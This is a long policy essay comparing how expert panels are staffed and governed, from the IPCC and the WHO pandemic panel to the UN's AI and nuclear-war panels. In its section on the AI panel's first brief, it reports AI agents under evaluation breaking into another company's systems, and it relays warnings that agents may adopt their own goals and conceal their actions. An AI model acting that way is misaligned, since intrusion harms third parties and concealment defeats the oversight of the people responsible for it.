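The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) concluded that the IPCC had no formal process or criteria for choosing authors. Some working group co-chairs had devised their own for the Fourth Assessment. People consulted for the review generally approved of the resulting teams, but few knew why the IPCC had chosen some authors over others, and many found the criteria arbitrary.

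The committee also thought the regional chapters relied too heavily on local authors. Five of the seven had at most one contributing author from outside the region, so some of the leading experts on a region had no part in the chapter about it. The committee supported special efforts to find local expertise, but wanted the best experts, wherever they lived, to judge the evidence.

Many respondents suggested that the IPCC consult academies, learned societies and universities to find more candidates, especially in developing countries. The committee, which academies had selected, reported this idea but did not formally recommend it.

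### What the IPCC changed

When governments discussed the report in October 2010, they accepted the recommendation on criteria but added that "formal criteria are included in the existing procedures", according to the IPCC (2011). The procedures did already call for a range of views, expertise and regions, but a Bureau did not have to report how it had applied these criteria. The IPCC amended its procedures in 2011, and its summary of the final decisions covers the changes to its management.

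| The review's recommendation | The IPCC's decision |
|---|---|
| Set formal criteria and a formal process for choosing authors | Added gender balance and a mix of new and experienced authors to the existing aims; required each Bureau to report on how it chose |
| Include outside experts in regional chapters when they have something essential to add | Wrote this into the procedures |
| Make the choice of people for scoping meetings more transparent | Set criteria and required a report |
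| Limit the chair and the working group co-chairs to one term | Agreed, for later elections |
| Elect an executive director to run the secretariat | Refused; the head of the secretariat remains an appointed official |

The new rules on authors came too late for the Fifth Assessment, which they were meant to improve, because the IPCC had already selected 831 authors and review editors for it by October 2010 (IPCC, 2010). The IPCC announced in June 2012 that it had finished implementing the recommendations.

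The duty to report has probably been the most useful change for outsiders. In 2025, the working groups published figures on the sex, region and experience of their nominees in the reports it requires. The review's effect on who gets chosen is harder to judge. Diab wrote in 2011 that more than 75% of IPCC authors lived and worked in developed countries. By Tandon's count, 42% of Seventh Assessment authors work in the global south, so the share from there has clearly risen. But research in those countries has also grown, and they now nominate more people.

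The committee pointed out that the co-chairs who led the writing of a report also chose its review editors, so the review was not truly independent. It suggested that an international scientific body might choose the review editors instead, but the working group Bureaus still choose both them and the authors. The InterAcademy Council's own process has a similar flaw, because the co-chairs who appoint the monitors also help to choose the panel.

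### Merit without a government veto

The main argument for academy nomination is that specialists are better than officials at judging other specialists. A ministry may know which scientists have advised it before, while a union of geophysicists should know who has done the best work on eruptions. Having many nominators also helps, because if one academy ignores a scientist, another could nominate them. The InterAcademy Council's rules on studies do not limit an academy to its own nationals.

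The second argument is that no government can block a name or a finding. The 2010 review supports this fairly well. Governments paid for much of it, but the committee still recommended that they create an elected post, which they refused to do. IPCC authors have less freedom because governments approve their summaries line by line.

The same freedom may make governments less likely to take up a panel's findings, since they had no part in choosing the experts. The 2010 review avoided this problem because the IPCC and the UN had asked for it, and the IPCC's member governments went through the recommendations at their sessions. If academies began a study on their own initiative, as the rules allow, no governments would already be expecting to consider its recommendations.

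### Who gets elected to an academy

Academies tend to elect people late in their careers and keep them for life, so their membership changes slowly. The best worldwide evidence concerns women. *Towards gender equality in scientific organizations* (ISC, IAP and SCGES, 2026) reports that women made up an average of 19% of national academies' members in 2025, up from 12% in 2015. At that pace, academies would need about 17 more years to reach 31%, which was roughly women's share of the world's scientists in 2022. The average was 35% in young academies, which some countries have for early-career researchers. These figures are only indirect evidence about age, but slow turnover should hold back younger scientists in much the same way.

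The way academies elect members may add to the problem. In the same survey, 90% of academies let existing members nominate new ones, and more than half allowed no other route. Women averaged 17% of the membership in the 77% of academies where all members vote on new candidates, and 34% where a committee decides. ISC, IAP and SCGES suggest that structured committees may be fairer than a vote of the whole membership. That could be right, but if young academies use committees more often, that would explain part of the gap. Only 70 of 149 academies gave usable answers, and those that took part may care more about the issue than the rest.

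Allowing self-nomination made no significant difference to women's share of members. Women's share of members was slightly higher than their share of nominees, as in the IPCC's 2025 selection. The larger obstacle seems to come earlier, when people decide whom to nominate.

An academy can also nominate people who are not its members, so a panel's membership need not resemble that of the academies that choose it. The 2010 committee did rather resemble them, as three of its twelve members were women, its chair was a university's president emeritus and its vice-chair was a professor emeritus. But one committee is little evidence, and the 2018 call included a promise to make every effort to balance gender, age and ethnicity. A panel's organisers could go further and ask young academies to suggest some of the candidates.

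### Autonomy and reach

An academy's independence from its government varies by country. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose president was one of the InterAcademy Council's co-chairs in 2010, is a state institution. An academy that depends on a ministry for its budget may hesitate to nominate the ministry's critics, and outsiders could not see whom it left out, just as they cannot with an IPCC focal point. There seem to be no worldwide figures on how many academies rely on state money. Funding would in any case be only a rough guide to independence, because a publicly funded academy that elects its own members and president may be freer than a poorer one whose president the government appoints.

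Under the two-thirds rule, no single dependent academy can impose or veto a candidate for a study, although it can still leave its own country's best critic off its list. The Science Council treats academies and research councils equally, which is riskier in this respect because it gives some government agencies the same right to nominate as independent academies.

The Partnership has members in just over 100 countries, so as many as 90 UN member states may have no academy in it. Mali's academy joined only in 2025. The older network's statutes let it admit an equivalent merit-based organisation where a country had no academy, and committed it to help set up new ones. A new academy with few staff may still struggle to answer a call for names within a few weeks. Academy nomination therefore has much the same gap as government nomination, where many focal points in poorer countries have put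 nobody forward. A panel that accepted names from both would miss fewer people, unless the countries with inactive focal points are also the ones without academies.

Academies are also a poor place to look for people who work in industry or on national security. There seems to be no international count of such members, but there is reason to expect few, because academies elect people for their published work and their reputation among other academics. Someone who designs vaccines for a company or studies weapons for a ministry may have little of either. None of the twelve members of the 2010 committee that reviewed the IPCC's procedures was listed under a company or a security agency. This did no obvious harm in that review, but it would matter more on a panel assessing nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

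The Science Council uses senior advisers to find people from business and policy, which suggests that it does not expect its members to nominate enough of them. Academies can find experts outside their own membership when they have to, and some carry out classified studies for their governments. But an international panel would ask them for names it could publish, and the experts who know most about a weapons programme may not be free to accept a nomination.

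## How do commissions picked by their chairs compare with mandated panels?

The one or two chairs who pick a commission's members look for experts among people they already know, as academies and ministries do. A chair who is a former president can recruit a retired health minister whom no academy would have nominated, and can fill the commission in weeks. Such a commission may still have a mandate from governments, as the best-known recent example did, but unlike the IPCC and UNSCEAR, it has no standing rules on who may join.

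### Choosing people to review the pandemic

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states take decisions, asked the organisation's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to start an independent evaluation of the response to COVID-19. Tedros therefore had to find people to judge his own organisation. In July he appointed Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as co-chairs of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. According to the panel's *Terms of Reference* (2020), he asked them to select the other members "to ensure maximum independence".

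Two other WHO reviews of the pandemic ran at the same time, and Tedros chose their members himself. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf explained in *Update from the Co-Chairs of The Independent Panel* (2020) that he appointed all 23 members of the committee that examined the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks. That committee gave its recommendations to Tedros, who passed them on to governments, while the Independent Panel reported to governments directly. Letting the co-chairs choose the panel's members put some distance between Tedros and the people judging him, although he had picked the co-chairs.

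The Independent Panel's co-chairs chose their 11 colleagues from more than 120 names suggested by member states and others, according to the panel's *Questions and Answers*. They looked for skills such as outbreak response and economic analysis, knowledge of the international system, and experience of similar reviews. They announced the members on 3 September, about two months after their own appointment. The panel's account gives no breakdown of these names, so outsiders can't work out success rates by region or sex, as they can for the IPCC.

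Governments could suggest people and comment on the draft terms of reference, but they had no vote on the members. Clark told reporters that the co-chairs had informed Tedros of their choices as a courtesy and that he had not tried to change them (Ravelo, *Here's what we know so far about the COVID-19 independent panel*, 2020). The co-chairs' choices included Joanne Liu, whom The Columbian described as an outspoken critic of WHO during the West African Ebola epidemic.

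The process went more smoothly than some observers had expected. In *Is Evaluating COVID-19 About the WHO or Country Responses?* (2020), Clift, a global health specialist at the think tank Chatham House, predicted that most governments would not want members who were likely to criticise them. But even the United States, which was leaving WHO and accusing it of colluding with China, told WHO's Executive Board that it supported the co-chairs' "organized approach and clear process", and asked mainly for earlier findings and more briefings (Giroir, *U.S. Statement at the WHO Special Session of the Executive Board*, 2020). If any government did press the co-chairs in private, the public would probably not know.

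The co-chairs also had considerable control over what the panel examined. The Assembly's request listed four topics, mostly about WHO, and referred to the "WHO-coordinated international health response", a phrase Clift called intentionally ambiguous. Some countries wanted a review of WHO, while WHO might have preferred one that looked equally at governments. The final terms of reference added the effectiveness of the whole international response and the pandemic's economic and social effects.

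The panel's members had more experience in government than in laboratory research. Three of the thirteen had been presidents or prime ministers, and others included a former foreign minister, a former finance minister and the former top civil servants of two health ministries. There were several doctors, including Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese lung specialist who first publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people, but the panel described none of its members as a virologist or an epidemiologist. The team was well suited to asking why officials had acted so late, but poorly suited to judging disputed studies of transmission. The panel partly made up for that weakness with commissioned papers, interviews and expert round tables on fifteen topics.

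The co-chairs also drew on a fairly small professional network. Two members had run the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and another had chaired WHO's oversight committee for emergencies. Both co-chairs had earlier ties to WHO, according to PBS. Edwards and Goh, in *Lessons learnt from other scientific panels on, or related to, human health*, compared six health panels and recommended wide public calls to guard against established networks and groupthink. They list the pandemic panel among those whose chairs or inner circle proposed all the members, overlooking the names that governments submitted. Their warning still applies, because the co-chairs could ignore any of those names.

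### What the panel asked for and what it got

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) came out on 12 May 2021, about a year after the Assembly's request. It recommended a pandemic treaty within six months, a Global Health Threats Council led by heads of state and government, and a fund that would spend $5–10 billion a year on preparedness and could release up to $100 billion in a crisis. It also recommended giving WHO the power to publish news of a dangerous outbreak without the affected government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice.

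A panel that needed governments to approve its text line by line would have struggled to keep that last demand. The report also blamed governments for acting slowly. The Independent Panel's accompanying press release, *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention* (2021), called February 2020 "a lost month" when many more countries could have acted, but it did not single out any country.

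The panel's recommendations give little reason to think that Tedros, the WHO Director-General who had appointed its co-chairs, got the report he wanted. Several would have given WHO more money and authority, but an ambitious Director-General would not have welcomed others, such as limiting future holders of the post to one seven-year term and leaving most buying of medical supplies to other bodies. The panel also judged that the world had taken too long to declare an international emergency, a decision that falls to the Director-General.

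Governments have acted on some of the advice, but slowly. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 (WHO), three and a half years after the panel's deadline. The agreement still lacks an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and tests that companies develop from them. Negotiators could not finish the annex for the May 2026 Assembly (Ghana News Agency, *Global panel urges urgent action on pandemic preparedness*, 2026) and now hope to finish it by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

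The panel had also wanted world leaders to adopt a declaration at the UN before the end of 2021. Governments adopted one in 2023 and another in October 2026. Friends of the High-Level Meeting's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026) reports that "an overwhelming majority" supported the second. A July draft of that declaration, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), still described the world as "insufficiently prepared" five years after the panel's report. Governments do not appear to have created the Global Health Threats Council.

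It is hard to say how much the choice of members affected any of this. Treaties are slow whoever proposes them, and others besides the panel wanted one. The members' standing probably helped them get meetings with ministers, but it could not make governments give WHO access to their territory.

### A chair who writes and governments that advise

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a formal role but no say in the final text. Countries at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for the series, and the British government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads the writing. The secretariat is housed in Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IISD.

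The latest edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives the chair "technical feedback only". According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), the independent experts who produced the report had "full discretion" over its content.

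Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated advisers for this edition. The 29 were Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, was not among them. A nomination shows support for the exercise but does not commit a government to the findings.

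The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of the advisers as of July 2025, shows that Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil a university professor, while Australia had yet to nominate anyone. A missing adviser does little harm, because the writers can carry on without one. But when a state sends nobody to UNSCEAR, only that state can fill the gap.

This split gives governments an early look at the evidence and a chance to correct mistakes. It also gives each government someone who understands the report, since the advisers have to promote its findings at home. If China's adviser objects to a paragraph, Bengio has to consider the objection but can keep the paragraph. But governments commit themselves to very little. A country whose adviser only commented on a draft can easily dismiss the report as someone else's work, which would be awkward if the country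 had approved the text line by line, as with an IPCC summary.

The chair's independence from most governments also depends on the support of the British government, which commissions the report and houses its staff. If it lost interest, it could probably stop the series even if the other 28 countries wanted it to continue.

### Panels without a mandate

Researchers can also set up a panel that no government has asked for. In 2026 the Earth System Governance Project, a network of researchers who study how societies manage environmental change, launched the International Panel on Earth System Governance. The project's *Introducing the International Panel on Earth System Governance* names Frank Biermann of Utrecht University as chair and the Global Challenges Foundation as funder. The organisers planned an open call for participants in May 2026. The coordinating lead authors are responsible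 for the content, and a board of prominent outsiders advises on strategy.

No ministry can veto this panel's authors, soften its wording or withdraw its mandate, but no government has promised to read its work. It will present its first report in September 2027 at the research network's annual conference, where most of the audience will already take the subject seriously. The panel also still depends on its sponsors, because a foundation can decline to renew a grant just as a ministry can.

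Before governments are ready to act, a panel of this kind can show that an assessment is possible and train people to write one. A government could later adopt or copy the panel. But the word "international" in its name means only that its scholars come from many countries, and it should not mislead anyone about the panel's status.

### Comparison with standing panels

The table sets these three bodies beside the IPCC and UNSCEAR, which have permanent mandates.

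| Body | Who can keep a person out | Range of expertise | Freedom to criticise governments | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Panel | The co-chairs | Government, health policy, economics, medicine | High; no government approves the text | Mandate over; some members campaign |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair's side for writers; each government for its own adviser | AI research and related fields | High on evidence; endorses no particular policy | New editions while a sponsor pays |
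| Panel on Earth System Governance | The organisers | Mainly social science | High | Depends on private funding |
| IPCC | The Bureau; focal points can leave people off their lists | Specialists for each chapter | Lower in the summaries, which governments approve | Permanent, with new authors each cycle |
| UNSCEAR | Each state, for its own seat | Radiation science | Limited by consensus among delegations | Permanent |

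Edwards and Goh rated the pandemic panel the most structurally independent of the six panels they assessed. Although the panel was reviewing WHO, its money came from WHO's own core budget. It refused all other contributions and hired its own secretariat, so no donor had a say over particular topics. Its short life probably helped too, since members who do not expect another term have less reason to please anyone.

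The same short life is a weakness once a commission has published its report. When an IPCC author retires, the IPCC still has a secretariat, a timetable and governments that expect another assessment. Velasco and colleagues credit UNSCEAR's permanence for its stability and legitimacy, but note that it can be slow to respond to new issues. Temporary commissions can bring in a fresh team for each crisis, but somebody has to persuade governments to create each one.

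The pandemic panel's members got round this in an unusual way, by continuing to work after their report. The Independent Panel's *Today's Panel Members* lists eight people, still led by Clark and Johnson Sirleaf. In November 2026 Michel Kazatchkine, one of the original members, addressed the governments negotiating the treaty's annex, according to the Independent Panel's website. The members now advocate for their own recommendations, which keeps attention on the report but makes them a poor choice to judge whether those recommendations worked.

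### Can one trusted chair replace a procedure?

People who favour chair-selected commissions can argue that a respected chair is more likely to produce a good panel than any set of selection rules. Such a chair has a strong reason to choose well, because everyone would know whom to blame for a bad choice and the chair's reputation would suffer. The chair can also balance the whole team at once, while a panel with a seat for each state has to take whomever the states send. On this view, governments accepted the pandemic panel because they trusted Clark and Johnson Sirleaf.

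Some member states complained about how Tedros had chosen the co-chairs. He replied that he had consulted governments, but that the consultation was "random and limited", according to ANI's *WHO's Tedros says appointment of IPPR co-chairs expedited to prevent delays* (2020). He said that involving all 194 countries in picking two people would have been very difficult and would have delayed the work. He was probably right about the delay. But the co-chairs went on to pick the other members, so any unfairness in his informal selection would have affected the whole panel.

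The co-chairs also followed a procedure, in which they asked governments for names, compiled a long list and published their criteria. Their success is therefore evidence that two people can run a simple procedure quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a chair who merely invites friends would do.

A partisan chair could do serious damage under this model. If a foundation sponsored a commission on engineered pathogens and appointed a chair known for opposing all research on dangerous viruses, the chair could select twelve qualified scientists who shared that view. All of them would pass a check of their publications. Critics would have no list of rejected candidates to cite, and the members might hesitate to challenge the person who had invited them. An IPCC chair with equally strong views could not do this, because the working groups' Bureaus select the authors.

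Appointing two chairs helps only if they would notice different things. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf came from different continents, but both were former heads of government who knew WHO from earlier work. A co-chair who was a virologist or a prominent critic of WHO might have questioned more of the other chair's assumptions, though the panel might also have worked more slowly.

Governments may keep following a biased commission even if it loses credibility. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection writes safety guidelines on radio waves and other electromagnetic fields. According to Edwards and Goh, its new members come only from proposals by its chairs or inner circle, and critics accuse it of bias and of leaving out inconvenient evidence. It now has a rival commission, but more than 100 countries have adopted its guidelines. If the critics are right, the loss of trust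 among some scientists has not corrected the problem.

Replacing a chair is another difficulty, which neither of the main cases has faced. The pandemic panel has kept its original co-chairs, and Bengio has led the AI report from the start. He is one of the most cited scientists in the field, and governments that disagree about much else have been willing to send advisers to work with him. A successor with less standing, or one who seemed close to a company or a government, would have the same wide discretion but less trust. UNSCEAR can survive an unpopular chair more easily, because its members elect the chair and do not owe their seats to the chair.

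The pandemic panel proposed a much stricter selection process for the Global Health Threats Council than the one used to choose its own members. The General Assembly would appoint two co-chairs, and the G20, a group of large economies, would nominate a third. The three chairs would suggest 18 members, including two from each of five regions, and the General Assembly would have to endorse them. The panel evidently thought that a permanent body needed more than well-chosen chairs. However, the council would have been a political body rather than a scientific one, so not all of its rules would suit an expert panel.

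## Can an open call avoid the weaknesses of the older models?

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by voting on a complete list, much as the pandemic panel had wanted it to do for the Global Health Threats Council. Anyone could apply, UN bodies screened the applicants, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. A UN panel on the effects of nuclear war had also begun with a public call a year earlier, but the Secretary-General appointed its members without a vote. An open call lets scientists apply even if their ministry is idle or hostile. But someone still has to choose among the applicants, and UN officials did most of that work for both panels.

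### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The rules for the AI panel are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that governments adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years. At most two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

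Governments asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call with published criteria. He had to choose people for their expertise in AI and related fields and their interdisciplinary perspective, while balancing regions and sexes. He also had to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". That phrase looks like a compromise. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

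The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to fill in a form in English and email a CV of no more than three pages. They needed no sponsor. The call covered fields from machine-learning methods to international law. The posts were unpaid, which favours people whose employers will let them do the work in paid time.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. About 1.5% of them got a seat, whereas 18% of IPCC nominations succeeded in 2025. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, as IISD reported, and the Assembly voted on it eight days later. Morse and colleagues had proposed a similar process, but they wanted a council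 of 40 member states to approve the list instead of the whole Assembly.

### One vote on forty names

Governments had created the panel without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. European allies of the United States voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

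The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members (AP, 2026).

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned Russian bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Ukrainian delegate said his links with Russian institutions, including the bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine could not vote against him alone because the Assembly decided on all 40 names together.

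Voting on the whole list makes it harder for governments to block individual experts. If governments had voted on each name, Ukraine's allies might have tried to remove Neznamov, and Russia might have retaliated against a Polish or Latvian member. Only people who offended no government would have remained. Under a single vote, a government that dislikes one expert must persuade a majority to reject the other 39 as well. The disadvantage is that a reasonable objection to one person also fails, unless the Secretary-General hears it before he publishes the list.

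### Who got the seats

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

| UN regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
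| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The Western group has about 15% of the UN's member states but more than a third of the seats. This is unsurprising, since much AI research takes place in those countries, but members' workplaces are even more concentrated than their nationalities. At least four of the eight Africans hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. At least seven members are based at universities or companies in the United States, although the UN lists only two as Americans. The others are Senegalese, Iranian, Latvian, Italian and Kittitian. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, so the limit on affiliations may have kept out a third member from either. The limit on nationality does less to spread the seats because so many scientists work abroad.

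At least 25 members are mainly academics, most of them computer scientists. The panel also has a philosopher, a physician, two physicists, a former chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund and a specialist in children's rights online. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

Four members work for the large American technology companies Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence when a tenth of its members work for it. Others have ties to their own governments. For example, one works at Australia's national science agency, and another chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office.

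### The AI panel's first publications

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, covers seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights, and warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

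Not everyone thought the report neutral. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models, which could lead governments to overlook those people's responsibility. Salvaggio also traces a gradual drift in this direction through earlier official definitions, including those of the OECD and the European Union. The omission may therefore not be due to the panel being made up largely of computer scientists, and a panel of government nominees might well have written something similar.

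The panel's first thematic brief, a short study of a single issue, appeared on 21 September. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The brief does not predict a severe loss of human control over AI.

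The brief is some evidence of independence, since the panel criticised practices at OpenAI, one of the most powerful companies in its field, little more than seven months after being appointed. But OpenAI was easier to criticise than some other companies, because the UN lists none of the panel's 40 members as an OpenAI employee. Singling out a government would be a harder test of independence, and the panel has yet to publish a finding that does so.

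### The panel on nuclear war

The last broad UN study of the effects of nuclear war dates from 1988. Ireland and New Zealand, with a coalition of 48 countries, proposed a new one in 2024, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025).

Only one of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the panel. On 1 November 2024, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal by 144 votes to three, with France, Russia and Britain against. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that China voted in favour and that India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

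The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) provides for 21 unpaid members who serve in a personal capacity. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, published the call on 3 February 2025, and individuals, scientific institutions and governments could all propose candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres drew on the expertise of UN agencies and chose the members based on scientific expertise, impartiality, geography and gender. He announced the 21 names on 17 July.

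The chair is Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist. She was a deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency from 2003 to 2010, according to TWAS, an academy for scientists from developing countries. New India Abroad's *Indian origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that one member, Manvendra Dubey, is an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government. Scientists at American institutions could join the panel even though the United States had abstained.

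In late 2026 the panel was still working on its final report, which is due in 2027. Its members must meet online at least once a quarter, and they can commission new studies and modelling, whereas the AI panel synthesises existing research. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes work in seven areas, from radiation and the atmosphere to agriculture and the social sciences. Its latest news is a speech by Cetto to the disarmament committee in October 2025. The resolution calls for one more progress briefing, during the Assembly session that began in September 2026. Until the report appears, outsiders can judge only who the members are and how they were chosen.

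### What governments gave up and what they kept

The largest change from the IPCC's system is in who can keep a person off the list.

| Step | IPCC authors | AI panel | Nuclear war panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put a name forward | Governments, observer organisations, Bureau members | The experts themselves; governments can also nominate | The experts themselves, institutions, governments |
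| Who screens | The working group's Bureau | Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office | The Secretary-General, with help from UN agencies |
| Who settles the list | The Bureau | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General |
| Who appoints | The Bureau | The General Assembly, in one vote | The Secretary-General |

Under an open call, scientists can apply even if their ministry forgets to nominate anyone or leaves out its critics. This helps people in countries with inactive focal points, provided they hear of the call. Governments could still nominate candidates, as Russia did with Neznamov, and the Secretary-General had to give such nominations "due consideration". The UN has not said how many of the 40 had a government's support, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a courtesy or a strong advantage.

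The Assembly's vote gave governments only crude power over the panel's membership, because they had eight days to look into 40 people and could only accept or refuse the whole list. A vote of this kind may have more influence before it is held, though the voting record would not show it, because a Secretary-General who wants the list to pass has a reason to avoid names that would unite a large bloc against it.

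The vote also gave opponents a second chance to object. The United States let the resolution on the AI panel pass by consensus in August 2025, then forced a vote on the members six months later. The disagreement over the nuclear war panel came at the start, and France, Russia and Britain had no later vote in which to reopen it. But 117 governments are now on record as accepting the AI panel's members, while the nuclear war panel has no such endorsement to cite if a nuclear-armed state calls its members biased.

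Governments' strongest power over the AI panel is deciding whether to continue its mandate, which they can do during a review in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, although the members' terms run until February 2029. A majority could end the panel, though no single government can recall a member. A member who wants a second term also has to consider the UN's views, since the resolution contains no rule on reappointment and the Secretary-General would presumably draw up the next list too.

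### Is the UN a more independent gatekeeper?

Supporters of the new route can argue that UN officials are safer selectors than ministries. They have no national research budget to defend, they can see all the applicants at once, and they can assemble a balanced team, which 195 focal points working separately cannot. The UN says that once members are appointed, the secretariat does not direct their scientific work and nobody at the UN has to approve their findings. Governments do not approve the panel's text either, whereas they do approve the IPCC's summaries, so the AI panel is clearly more independent than the IPCC on this point.

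But UN bodies have their own interests. Oweke describes UN organisations fighting over responsibility for AI as donor money shrinks, and says governments wanted to limit the UN's role in the panel to administration and logistics. Governments were also unwilling to leave the secretariat to the digital office alone. Yet that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the telecommunication agency and UNESCO, and the same three bodies reviewed the candidates. An applicant who had publicly argued for taking AI work away from one of them would have had reason to worry. There is no evidence that any of them favoured friendly candidates, but outsiders could not easily find such evidence if it existed.

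The small number of seats makes the screeners' judgement unusually important. If one applicant in ten was good enough for the panel, the reviewers and Guterres would have had 260 suitable people for 40 seats, and would have had to reject 220 of them on grounds other than basic competence. The published criteria allow many different panels to be chosen from such a pool, including one with twice as many social scientists or one with nobody from a technology company.

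The American complaint about transparency therefore has some merit, even though it came from a government that objected to the panel's existence and might have voted against any list. The UN published the criteria, the number of applications and the names of the reviewing bodies, but not a shortlist or figures on applicants by region, sex or field. The IPCC's working groups publish much of this information about their nominees, so outsiders can look for signs of bias, which they cannot do for the AI panel. The UN's description of how it chose the nuclear war panel is even less detailed and omits the number of candidates.

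The question of who checked the candidates' interests became more pressing in September 2026, when the news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). Applicants had to disclose their interests to the UN, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

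Some of this secrecy has a purpose. Scientists may not apply if a public rejection could embarrass them, and an applicant from a repressive country may not want the government to know they applied. But the UN could publish the number of applicants from each region, the number with government backing and the success rate of each group without identifying anyone.

The IPCC's member governments set its rules for writing and reviewing reports. The AI panel's founders left such rules out of the resolution because, Oweke says, they could not agree on them, so the panel's leaders have to write their own. In the Assembly debate, Britain urged the members to settle how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. Clear rules would help readers decide how much weight to give a text that no government has reviewed.

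### Will governments ignore experts they did not choose?

The United States may ignore the AI panel, which matters because many of the leading AI companies are American. But this is weak evidence that open calls cause governments to lose interest. The American delegate's main objection was that the UN should not deal with AI governance at all, and giving governments a stronger right to nominate experts would not have addressed that. The United States also announced its withdrawal from the IPCC, where governments have far more say.

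Developing countries are a better test, because they had asked for a larger part in nominations and did not get it. They still supported the result. Uruguay, speaking for their main negotiating bloc and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China and Iran used the debate to say what they wanted from the panel, such as attention to the needs of countries at different stages of development. Governments that planned to ignore the panel would have had little reason to do this. Developing countries may have been content because the list included many of their nationals. If so, the balance of the membership helped secure the kind of support that government nomination helps secure at the IPCC.

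However, a government can easily vote for a list of panel members and never read the panel's reports. The problem is worse for the nuclear war panel. The 144 states that backed it mostly have no nuclear weapons and need little persuading that nuclear war would be terrible. France, Russia and Britain could have nominated scientists like anyone else, but they can fairly say that they never wanted the study. If the report finds that smoke from burning cities would cause famine far from the war, they may dispute the modelling, and they will have no nominee whose judgement they have publicly endorsed. A say in the membership might not have changed their minds, but it would have made the findings slightly harder for them to dismiss.

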